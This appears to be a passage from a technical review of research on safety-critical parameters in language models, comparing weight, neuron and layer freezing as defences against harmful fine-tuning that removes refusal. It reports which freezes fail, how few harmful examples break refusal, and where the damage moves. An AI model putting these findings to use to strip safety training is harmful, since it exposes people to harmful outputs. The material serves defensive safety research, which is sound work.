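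To test freezing, Poppi and colleagues selected the weights that ranked in the top 20% for all five languages they compared. With English training data, these weights made up 45.8% of the top-20% list in Qwen and 97.9% in Llama, or roughly 9% and 20% of the weights that the method scores. The researchers froze these weights, repeated the attack with the same settings and ran the search again.

The second search returned none of the weights found in the first, because those weights were frozen. A frozen weight does not change, so the first factor in its score is zero and it can't rank near the top. They count the lack of overlap as evidence for a new pathway, but we would expect it with or without one. The result of copying the newly found changes into the intact model is more informative.

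| Test language, Qwen-2-7B | Intact model | Full attack | First set copied in | Second set copied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 23.8% | 17.5% |

In the last column, the weights that Poppi and colleagues first identified all have their safety-trained values, but the model still gives harmful replies to 30.5% of the English prompts. So at least two separate sets of changes can do about the same damage.

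Poppi and colleagues say this confirms that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways, but that claim goes somewhat further than their data. They did not check whether the frozen weights still produce their old output in the attacked model, so those weights may instead have stopped receiving their usual input. They also chose the first set of weights for its role in an attack, not in refusals, so it may differ a lot from what Wei and colleagues call a safety-critical region. They do not report how often the model with frozen weights gave harmful replies after fine-tuning, so we cannot tell whether freezing weakened the attack at all.

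After the freeze, the lists for the five languages overlapped by 99.9%, compared with 45.8% before. Poppi and colleagues infer that few of the remaining weights carry information about safety, but the increase is hard to interpret. The overlap would also rise if the short training run had left most of the remaining weights unchanged, because those weights would score zero in every language and the lists would fill up with the same changed weights.

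### Freezes that protected refusal

Li and Kim report much better results from freezing neurons. They sorted neurons into four groups, using the size of each neuron's outgoing weights and how much its activity varies on refusals and on ordinary answers. In Llama2-7B-chat, 1.3% of neurons matter only for safety, 13.3% only for utility and 14.8% for neither. The remaining 70% or so, called complex units, serve both. They froze either the safety neurons and the top 6% of complex units, about 7% of the model, or the safety neurons and all the complex units, about 72%.

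Freezing all of a neuron's weights protects it better than freezing only some of them. If Wei and colleagues chose which weights to freeze row by row, as they did for deletion, then even their largest freeze left about 30% of each row trainable, so fine-tuning could still alter every neuron. Li and Kim freeze all of a neuron's weights and conclude from their results that the neuron is the basic unit of safety.

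After training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, Llama2-7B-chat had an ASR of 5.3% on AdvBench without a freeze, 3.0% with the smaller freeze and 2.1% with the larger one. On HEx-PHI, the share of replies with the worst grade was 16.1%, 7.2% and 4.5%, respectively. The frozen models trained for twice as many epochs as the unfrozen one, reached the same or a lower training loss, and were about as accurate on ten ordinary tasks. Slower learning therefore probably doesn't explain the benefit here, though it might in Wei and colleagues' experiment with 10 examples.

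Freezing helped less in models that fine-tuning damaged more. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Dolly raised its ASR from 1.5% to 61.2% without a freeze, to 51.4% with the smaller freeze, and to 40.6% with the larger one. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on Alpaca raised its ASR from 15.2% to 89.6% without a freeze, and to 74.0% and 72.2% with the two freezes. Li and Kim respond that a model with weak initial safety training has less to preserve. This explanation fits Mistral but not Llama-3, which refused almost all harmful requests before fine-tuning.

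They attribute the damage to fine-tuning converting neurons from safety to utility, but their own counts for Llama2-7B-chat on Dolly only weakly support this. Of the 1.3% of neurons that served only safety, about a third stayed in that group and the rest became complex units, which still serve safety, so none became utility neurons. Another 1.32% of all neurons moved from the complex group to the utility group, but 1.12% moved the other way. A neuron can also change groups while its own weights stay the same, because the grouping depends on its activity and therefore on its inputs, so these counts can't show that fine-tuning overwrites safety neurons.

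Yiran Zhao, Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed freezing an even smaller set in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They identify fewer than 1% of neurons as safety-critical and freeze the ones that general language ability doesn't need. Li and Kim tested this on Llama2-7B-chat with Alpaca, freezing 0.4% of neurons. ASR on AdvBench barely changed, at 5.2% compared with 5.3% without a freeze, but the share of HEx-PHI replies that Llama-Guard judged unsafe fell from 18.4% to 13.3%. Li and Kim's own method, which froze 7%, reached 12.1%. They had an interest in their own method doing better, but the HEx-PHI result is rather favourable to the earlier one, given how few neurons it froze.

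The best evidence that the choice of weights matters comes from Weiwei Qi, Zefeng Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They score each weight by its expected safety impact (ESI):

$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i)=\bigl|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}S(\theta)\,\bigr|$$

$S$ is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the model's replies to harmful requests are safe. The standard deviation $\sigma$ comes from the model's existing weights and serves as an estimate of how far fine-tuning is likely to move a weight. ESI therefore estimates the effect of changing a weight by a typical amount rather than deleting it. When Weiwei Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top 1% of weights by ESI in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ASR on the HarmBench test set rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. ASR was 37.6% when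 they added noise to the top 1% by SNIP score, and 15.6% when they added it to random weights.

Their defence, Safety Preserving Adaptation, trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores and freezes the other 90%. They trained three models on news classification, medical questions and school mathematics for about 1,000 steps each. In the control, they trained a random 10% of the weights instead.

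| Rise in ASR over nine runs (percentage points) | Random 10% trained | Lowest-scoring 10% trained |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.8 to 11.4 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 15.3 to 17.8 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

The abstract's claim that degradation stays within 1% is slightly generous given the WildJailbreak results, but the contrast with the control is large. Both versions learned the tasks about equally well. On school mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with the lowest-scoring weights and to 77.8% with the random ones. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so some partial loss of safety may not show up, but the same rule applied to the control.

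This is good evidence that some weights are much safer to train than others, but not that the dangerous ones are few. The effect of fine-tuning on safety is roughly the sum of the effects of changing each trained weight, and training only the lowest-scoring weights tends to keep each of those effects small. This would work equally well if safety depended on half the model. Weiwei Qi and colleagues did not report what happens when only the highest-scoring 1% of weights are frozen, which would directly test whether the safety-critical region is sparse.

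### Why the results disagree

The comparison below covers the main freezing results and gives ASR as percentages. The figures for Yiran Zhao and colleagues' method come from Li and Kim's test.

| Study and model | Frozen | Training data and dose | Scorer | ASR without freeze | ASR with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama2-7B-chat | 67% of weights | 10 Alpaca examples | Refusal phrases | 53 | 23 |
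| Wei and colleagues, Llama2-7B-chat | 67% of weights | 100 Alpaca examples | Refusal phrases | 94 | 89 |
| Poppi and colleagues, Qwen-2-7B | About 9% of weights | 100 harmful examples | Two judge models | 50.8 | Not reported |
| Li and Kim, Llama2-7B-chat | About 7% of neurons | 52,000 Alpaca examples | Refusal phrases | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Li and Kim, Llama-3-8B | Safety neurons and top 6% of complex units, plus the first 12 layers | Dolly | Refusal phrases | 61.2 | 51.4 |
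| Yiran Zhao and colleagues' method, Llama2-7B-chat | 0.4% of neurons | 52,000 Alpaca examples | Refusal phrases | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Weiwei Qi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 90% of weights | 4,000 news items | GPT-4o, top grade only | 25.4 (random 90% frozen) | 15.8 (15.0 before training) |

Li and Kim say their method succeeds where Wei and colleagues' failed, because theirs preserves safety after fine-tuning on the whole Alpaca dataset and the earlier one failed after 50 examples. But the two studies got very different results even with no weights frozen. The same Llama-2 model, trained on the same dataset and scored by the same kind of phrase check, had an ASR of 94% after 100 examples in Wei and colleagues' study and 5.3% after 52,000 in Li and Kim's. Li and Kim's freeze on Llama-2 therefore had far less damage to prevent. Something else in the training or testing must differ, perhaps the learning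 rate, the number of passes over the data or the format of the prompts.

Most of the other differences don't explain the disagreement. These two studies both scored responses by looking for refusal phrases, so the scoring method can't account for the gap between them. The difference in the number of examples would predict the opposite result. So would the difference in the amount frozen, because freezing 7% helped in one study and freezing 67% failed in the other. Freezing whole neurons may help, but it can't be essential, since Weiwei Qi and colleagues froze individual weights and preserved refusal best of all.

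The amount of damage fine-tuning does without a freeze better explains the results. In Li and Kim's phrase-check results for Llama-2, where unfrozen training left ASR at 5% to 12%, the smaller freeze prevented 46% to 71% of the rise. For Llama-3 and Mistral, where unfrozen training left ASR at 14% to 97%, it prevented 16% to 30%. Wei and colleagues' largest freeze prevented more than half of the damage from 10 examples but only about a twentieth of the damage from 100. Freezing seems to delay the loss of refusal under mild training but fail under stronger training. This pattern is only suggestive, because the models also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet tested the newer methods against a matched random freeze under Wei and colleagues' training settings.

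Whether freezing works probably also depends on the content of the data. All the successful freezes used harmless data, where the loss of refusal is a side effect. Freezing the sensitive weights barely hinders such training, because the model can usually learn the task through other weights, and the objective doesn't reward finding another way to bypass refusal. With harmful examples, the objective is compliance, so training keeps pushing the model to comply through whatever weights remain free. Poppi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Wei and colleagues' freeze failed on harmless data.

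Fine-tuning can also be restricted by limiting how far the parameters may move or which gradient directions training may follow. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that these limits, too, leave room for harmful solutions. A limit on distance still allows a short move in a direction that strongly affects refusal. The other limit can block the directions that weaken refusal fastest at the start of training, but those directions may change as the model changes.

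## Freezing whole layers and tracking where the damage moves

Freezing selected weights still lets fine-tuning change the inputs they receive from earlier layers. Freezing whole layers partly solves this problem. Freezing a block of layers that starts at the first one solves it completely, because the block then computes exactly what it did before on the same text.

### Safety layers and the defence built on them

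The best-known layer-freezing method fixes the weights of a group of layers in the middle of the model. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and colleagues argue that a small set of consecutive middle layers is crucial for distinguishing malicious questions from normal ones.

They located these "safety layers" in two steps. First, they compared the vectors that pairs of prompts produce at each layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the middle layers, the vectors for two normal prompts become more similar than those for a normal prompt and a malicious one. According to Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on the paper, pre-trained versions of the models lack this gap, which suggests that safety training creates it.

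The second step determines where the band begins and ends. Shen Li and colleagues multiplied the weights in a candidate band by a factor above 1 and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill the process?" They then widened the band one layer at a time. Adding a layer that contributes to safety should raise the count, while adding an unrelated layer should weaken the effect. The tests in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* failed to reproduce this step.

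The resulting bands are layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6–11 in gemma-2b-it and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. Each band covers between 16% and 33% of its model's layers, so a "small" region here is several times larger than Wei and colleagues' 3% of weights.

The defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes the band of layers and trains everything else. Shen Li and colleagues report that SPPFT largely preserves safety and performs about as well on the new task as full fine-tuning.

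Accounts of the test data differ. Baek lists four kinds: normal data, "implicit attack" data, backdoor data (which teach a special response to a trigger) and openly harmful data. Jungseob Lee and colleagues mention only backdoor and ordinary instruction data. The abstract of the first version, *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), also mentions only non-malicious backdoor data and normal data, so the harmful-data test may have been added later.

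### The depth at which refusal returns

Jungseob Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing on harmful data after first measuring where an unrestricted attack does its damage. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three runs per setting. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on Llama), two sizes of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Their main measure is the share of AdvBench requests that the model refuses in fluent text, so higher is safer. All six models lost nearly all refusal after 100 harmful examples.

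To locate the damage, they used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. They ran the intact and damaged models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's vectors with the intact model's while the damaged model read the prompt and at every step of its reply.

This procedure is equivalent to a change of weights. Let $L$ stand for all the layers up to the patched one and $U$ for those above it, with subscript 0 for the intact model and 1 for the attacked one. The attacked model computes $U_1(L_1(x))$. The patch discards everything $L_1$ produced and puts the intact output in its place, so the patched model computes

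$$U_1(L_0(x))$$

The patched model computes what the attacked model would if someone restored its original weights in every layer up to the patch and left the later layers damaged.

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to deeper layers. In the Llama runs with 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate was 0.00–0.05 with the patch at layer 12 and 0.77–0.91 with it at layer 15. Jungseob Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer at which patching restores refusal to half its maximum under patching. On average, this depth was about halfway through the network in four models, 65% of the way through in Qwen and 81% in Yi. In all six models, it was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that broke refusal.

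A control on Llama suggests that the effect of copying vectors from an intact model depends on whether the source prompt is harmful, and partly on whether it is the same request. When the vectors came from a harmless prompt, refusal never exceeded 0.10. Vectors from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the maximum in the middle layers.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying intact states into a damaged run shows which states are sufficient to restore a behaviour, but not that the behaviour is stored there. Similarly, according to *Weight Patching* (2026), the method finds where a signal takes effect, which can be a place that only routes or combines signals from elsewhere. The transition also gives only an upper limit on where the damage lies. On Llama, the changes that matter could be spread over layers 0 to 15 in many ways.

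Still, patching gives evidence that freezing cannot, because the attack was free to change every layer. In Llama, restoring the layers below layer 15 brought refusal back even with the changes above it left in place, so the attack depended on its changes to the lower half of the model. This fits a broad version of the overwriting claim, in which fine-tuning damages something refusal needs, but the damaged region could be as large as half the network.

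### Whether the damaged model still recognises harm

Jungseob Lee and colleagues also trained a probe on each intact model's activity to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the attacked model. They measured the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, the AUROC was still 0.750–0.995 across the six models.

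A successful probe is weak evidence that the mechanism added by safety training survived the attack, so it does little to support the bypass claim that the attack leaves recognition of harm intact and only disconnects it from refusal. Newly trained probes separated the same prompts almost as well in three base models that had never had safety training, scoring 0.907–0.944, compared with 0.946–0.976 in their safety-trained counterparts. A classifier that saw only the words in the prompts reached 0.834–0.846. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) likewise found that simple classifiers could separate malicious from normal prompts in early layers with close to 100% accuracy, and attributed this to pre-training.

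After fine-tuning, the probe still ranks prompts well, but its original threshold often no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose a probe labels a prompt harmful when its score is above 0, and two harmful prompts score 2 and 3 while two harmless ones score −2 and −1. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the ranking stays perfect, but the probe labels all four prompts harmless. Something similar happened in the attacked models, where the probe's accuracy at the original threshold was at most 0.60 in 49 of 72 measurements (guessing would give 0.50). If later layers use the signal in a similarly fixed way, they may also treat harmful requests as harmless.

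These results seem to conflict with Shen Li and colleagues' finding that pre-trained models lack the gap in the middle layers, but cosine similarity and probes measure different things. The vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet a probe can separate them perfectly by the sign of the second number. If safety training changed them to (10, 5) and (10, −5), the similarity would fall to 0.6, but the probe would do no better than before. Safety training may amplify a distinction that is already present in the pre-trained model.

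### Freezing everything up to the transition depth

Jungseob Lee and colleagues froze every layer from the bottom up to roughly each model's transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell from 0.91–1.00 to 0.00–0.04, about as far as without the freeze, which suggests that the attack doesn't need to change the lower layers.

They also froze the same number of layers at the top of the network, a kind of control that Wei and colleagues' freezing test lacked. If freezing the lower layers helps more than freezing the top ones, the position of the frozen layers must matter, not only how much of the model can be trained.

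In the table below, "unsafe" is the share of replies that Llama-Guard rates as unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Refusal, control | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
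| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.00 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

Neither freeze improved the refusal measure. Unsafe ratings fell when the lower layers were frozen, and the control showed little of this drop, so the position of the frozen layers matters for the content of the replies.

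When the lower layers $L_0$ are frozen during the attack, training produces new upper layers $U_2$, and the resulting model $U_2(L_0(x))$ complies. The patched model $U_1(L_0(x))$, whose upper layers come from an attack on the whole network, refuses. Both models have the same intact lower layers, so the difference comes entirely from what the upper layers learned. Changes to the upper layers are therefore enough to break refusal when training can change only those layers, but not when it can change the whole network.

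This is better evidence for bypass than the experiments with frozen weights, because refusal fails even though the frozen block still produces its old output on any given text.

However, the upper layers are also part of the refusal mechanism. Refusal depends on a direction in the model's internal vectors, and refusal disappeared when Jungseob Lee and colleagues removed that direction from only the final layer of intact models. The attack may therefore have overwritten something in the upper layers that refusal depends on, instead of building a new route around the lower ones. The freezing experiment shows that fine-tuning can bypass the frozen block, but not that it leaves every safety-critical weight working.

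The results also count against the idea that safety training is easy to bypass because the safety-critical region is small. The frozen blocks covered between half and five-sixths of each model's layers. In a further test, Jungseob Lee and colleagues froze every layer except the last. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi refused at most 13% of harmful requests. Refusal was easy to remove in these four models even with nearly all the layers protected, so easy removal doesn't require a sparse safety region.

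The freeze also fails under full fine-tuning, at least on Llama, where refusal ended at 0.00–0.01. Jungseob Lee and colleagues also tested the bands that Shen Li and colleagues published for their four models. Refusal fell from at least 0.93 before the attack to 0.00–0.19, and the published bands did no better overall than equally wide bands higher up.

Freezing a middle band of layers leaves the first few trainable, and changing only those can be enough for an attack to succeed. When only the bottom four layers could change, refusal fell to 0.00–0.32 in all six main models, and Llama-Guard rated 50% to 95% of replies unsafe. The frozen layers received altered inputs, so this is not a clear case of bypass.

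### Where the damage moved

Jungseob Lee and colleagues then patched the models in which they had frozen layers during the attack. On Llama, they compared several ranges of frozen layers, each starting at the first layer, after training on 100 harmful examples.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth in the three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
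| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Some of this movement is inevitable. A frozen layer has the same output in the intact and attacked models, so patching there changes nothing. If the attack succeeds, the transition must therefore lie above the frozen block. The size of the jump is more informative. With layers 0–17 frozen, the transition could have moved only as far as layer 18, but it moved to 27 or 28. Refusal stayed close to zero even when the patch restored everything through layer 24, so the changes in the last seven layers were enough to suppress it. In the unrestricted attack, refusal was not suppressed even by the changes to all sixteen layers above layer 15.

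The first freeze in the table covered only layers 0–5, and the transition stayed at layer 15, so freezing some layers doesn't by itself push the damage upward. The transition moved clearly only when the frozen layers included the place where recovery had occurred before.

Patching in the opposite direction gave a consistent result. The intact Llama model refused 93–95% of harmful requests. When Jungseob Lee and colleagues replaced its layer-28 states with those of the model attacked with layers 0–17 frozen, it refused none, and the same happened at layers 30 and 31. Control patches from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 70–85%. The later states therefore carry the effect of the attack, although copying in another model's states does some damage of its own.

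Llama's large jump seems unusual. In the other five models, the transition landed two to nine layers above the frozen block. For OLMo-2-7B it barely moved, from layers 15–18 without the freeze to layer 18 with it. The full series of freezes covers only Llama, and all the attacks used one harmful dataset and one training objective, so the relocation may differ in other settings. The failure of the freeze at 100 examples is more general.

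Jungseob Lee and colleagues compare this with earlier work on editing facts in language models, where the layer that patching identified for a fact was not the best layer to edit. In both cases, where a behaviour could be restored was a poor guide to where to intervene.

### When freezing helps

The near-zero refusal rates understate the freeze's effect. Across the six models, the share of replies that Llama-Guard rated safe despite containing no recognised refusal rose from 7% without a freeze to 30% with the lower layers frozen. Only one of these 535 replies was degenerate text, and two-thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. A typical one repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. Some of the safety training evidently survived, although most replies were still unsafe in five of the six models.

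The choice of measure matters even more when fine-tuning can change only the last layer. Under this restriction, Qwen refused only 7–10% of harmful requests, but Llama-Guard rated at most 3% of its replies unsafe. With the same restriction, 45–62% of Llama's replies were unsafe, so the defence doesn't work in general even when it is measured by safe replies instead of refusals.

The two OLMo models also kept much of their ordinary refusal under the tightest freezes. With only the last two layers trainable, the 7B model refused 33–50% of requests and the 13B model 71–78%. With only one layer trainable, they refused 66–73% and 90–96%. In the control, which left the first two layers trainable instead, the 7B model refused at most 27% and the 13B model at most 3%, so the protection did not come only from limiting how much of the model was trainable. It is unclear why the OLMo models differ from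 the other four.

Freezing the lower layers was much more effective against small doses of harmful data. The next table gives refusal rates at doses where the unrestricted attack worked. OLMo-2-13B is missing because the attack did not break its refusal at the low doses tested.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Lower layers frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
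| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the layers preserved nearly all refusal behaviour and clearly beat the control. On Yi, the control worked almost as well, so the benefit there may come from training fewer layers. The protection works only over a narrow range. On Llama, it still held at ten examples but had failed by twenty-five. Jungseob Lee and colleagues propose five checks, one of which is to report how much fine-tuning makes a defence fail.

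A run on five examples is also shorter than a run on a hundred, so the low-dose results might reflect the shorter training more than the smaller amount of harmful data. Experiments with mixed data make this less likely. Jungseob Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples in every run and varied the harmful share. When 5% of the examples were harmful, refusal was 0.74–0.92 with the lower layers frozen, 0.00–0.10 with no layers frozen and 0.02–0.06 in the control. The frozen model still learned the ordinary task, though slightly less well than the unfrozen one. With the lower layers frozen, refusal fell to 0.08–0.14 at a 15% harmful share and was at most 0.04 at 35%.

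*Safety Anchor* found a similar limit in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, where defences that restrict parameters became much weaker as the share of harmful data rose from 5% to 30%. Freezing layers could therefore help a company whose customers' data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but it offers little protection against someone who chooses the data.

A defender can also repair the model after fine-tuning. *SLDR* (2026) still looks for safety-sensitive layers, but uses them to target the repair. Unlike earlier searches for safety layers, it explicitly distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that decrease it. Jungseob Lee and colleagues instead tried removing the main directions of the fine-tuning update, and found that this restores refusal only under some training conditions.

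## How far the identified region depends on the method and the data

Freezing and repair both start with deciding which part of the model matters for safety. Most studies do this once, with one set of harmful prompts. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (October 2026) still uses AdvBench for safety and a cleaned version of Alpaca for utility, as Wei and colleagues did in 2024. If the region is a property of the model and not of the search, searching with other harmful prompts should find the same region. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, by Zongmin Li, Jian Su and colleagues, tests this.

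### Four searches, ten datasets each

They repeated four published searches: Wei and colleagues' scoring of individual weights (with SNIP and with Wanda), the SafeNeuron search for neurons, the NLSR search within LoRA adapters, and Shen Li and colleagues' search for safety layers.

SafeNeuron is the method Yiran Zhao and colleagues used to choose which neurons to freeze. For a harmful query $x$, the importance of neuron $N$ in layer $i$ is

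$$\lVert h_{\setminus N,\,i}(x)-h_i(x)\rVert_2$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the layer's output and $h_{\setminus N,\,i}(x)$ is its output with the neuron set to zero. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold for every query in the dataset. The score counts any change in the layer's output, not only changes that affect refusal, so a neuron that matters for all text can qualify. And because a neuron must pass on every query, adding queries to the dataset can only shrink the region.

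Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, wanted to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. They train a LoRA adapter for safety and then exaggerate what it learned. If $W_0$ is the adapter after instruction tuning and $W_a$ the safer one after preference training, the exaggerated adapter is

$$W_e=(1+\beta)\,W_a-\beta\,W_0$$

with $\beta = 0.9$. They simplify it to fewer directions, much as ActSVD does, and select the largest remaining entries, by default 20% of them. So NLSR looks for large entries in a safety update, whereas SafeNeuron looks for large effects of removal.

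Zongmin Li and colleagues ran each search on ten datasets that mix several kinds of harm. One came from the source used in the original paper, and they sampled the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety questions and answers. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. The table gives the intersection over union (IoU) of the ten resulting regions, before and after subtracting the region that the same search finds for ordinary instructions. The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different thresholds.

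| Search | What it selects | IoU | IoU after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| Safety layers | Layers | Could not identify | Could not identify |

If the dataset made no difference, every IoU would be 1. Zongmin Li and colleagues call the overlap low to moderate and conclude that the regions, at least as researchers currently define and find them, are unlikely to be an intrinsic part of the model.

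### What an overlap of 0.29 means

For the top 1% of weights by SNIP score in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ten regions had an IoU of 0.29. The weights common to all ten can make up much more than 29% of each region, because IoU divides by the union of the regions, which can be much larger than any one of them. The study does not calculate how much of each region is shared. The following calculation is not from the study and uses only the definition of IoU.

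Let each region have size 1, and let $f$ be the part that appears in all ten. Suppose first that the remaining weights of each region appear in no other region. The union then has size $f + 10(1-f)$, so

$$\frac{f}{f+10(1-f)}=0.29 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 0.80$$

Now suppose instead that every weight outside the common core appears in nine of the ten regions, the most it can without joining the core. The remainders then take up only a ninth as much space:

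$$\frac{f}{f+\tfrac{10}{9}(1-f)}=0.29 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 0.31$$

With an IoU of 0.29, the weights common to all ten regions could make up anywhere from 31% to 80% of each region. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have about one weight in $10^{20}$ in common, so in a model with seven billion weights they would share none.

Pairs of regions must overlap even more. If ten regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.29, two of them share, on average, at least 67% of their weights. This is because if the weights outside the core each appear in only a few regions, the core makes up a large share of each region, and if they appear in many, pairs also share many of those weights. Calling the IoU "low to moderate" is fair, but it makes the regions sound more different than they are.

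Overlap can easily exceed chance, though, because some weights score high on almost any text. When Zongmin Li and colleagues removed the top 2% of weights by utility score, the IoU fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Subtraction takes weights out of both the intersection and the union, so the ratio falls only if utility weights make up a larger share of the intersection than of the union. Some of the overlap among the ten searches therefore reflected general language ability. If the regions remain about equal in size, an IoU of 0.18 is still consistent with a common core that makes up 20% to 69% of each region.

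The set of selected weights varies more with the data when the threshold is stricter. For SNIP on the same model, the IoU is 0.29 for the top 1% of weights and 0.42 for the top 9%. For Wanda, it rises from 0.57 to 0.72.

NLSR's IoU of 0.01 on Mistral-7B limits the common core to between 1% and 9% of each region. This looks like the worst failure, but it may have a technical cause. Swapping two columns of $B$ along with the matching rows of $A$ moves the selected entries but leaves the LoRA update $BA$ unchanged. If the adapters for different datasets start from different random values, training could produce similar updates with the large entries of $B$ and $A$ in different places. The IoUs of 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that this isn't the usual outcome.

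These results refute the idea of a fixed safety region with exact borders, but a shared core with a variable edge remains possible. Zongmin Li and colleagues suggest that the region could be a rough area without a precise boundary. They also raise the possibility that safety is distributed and depends on the input, or that other neurons take over when the region is frozen.

### Which changes in the data matter

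Adding more data of the same kind changes the result much less than adding data from a different source. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zongmin Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and measured the overlap after subtracting utility. When they started with the original dataset, the last of the nine PKU samples lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, so the overlap seemed to be converging. When they added the original dataset last, it lowered the IoU by 23.7%. The final overlap is the same in either order, so the original dataset is the one that differs from the rest. Its questions differ slightly in meaning from the PKU samples, while the nine samples are nearly identical to one another on average.

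A researcher who checks stability by resampling one source would therefore get a reassuring answer that may not hold for another source.

They also built datasets that each covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, types of harm with more similar questions tended to give more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. This is only suggestive, because five categories give just ten pairs and the SNIP correlations on Llama-2-7B-Chat were not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, with twelve categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. SafeNeuron regions still differed between datasets, so something other than the average meaning of the questions must affect them.

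In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement. They trained a linear probe on each layer's MLP activity to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then selected the neurons with unusually large positive probe weights. Regions from two harmful datasets had an average IoU of 90.2% across ten models. An IoU for two regions can't be compared directly with one for ten, because adding a region can never raise the IoU. Even so, the selected regions look fairly stable.

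Changing only the random seed for training the probe gave a lower average IoU, 76.8%, so the seed surprisingly mattered more than the choice of harmful questions. Using the same harmless prompts and probe settings probably raised the overlap between datasets. A more basic limitation is that the score identifies neurons that predict whether a prompt is harmful. Wei and colleagues' experiments with attention heads showed that this information is available in many places that refusal may not depend on. The score could therefore identify the same neurons consistently even if refusal doesn't depend on them.

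### The failed search for safety layers

The layer search has two stages, and only the second failed. The first produced the most consistent result in the study. Zongmin Li and colleagues found that the vectors for harmful and harmless questions separate in the middle layers, at almost the same depths in all ten datasets.

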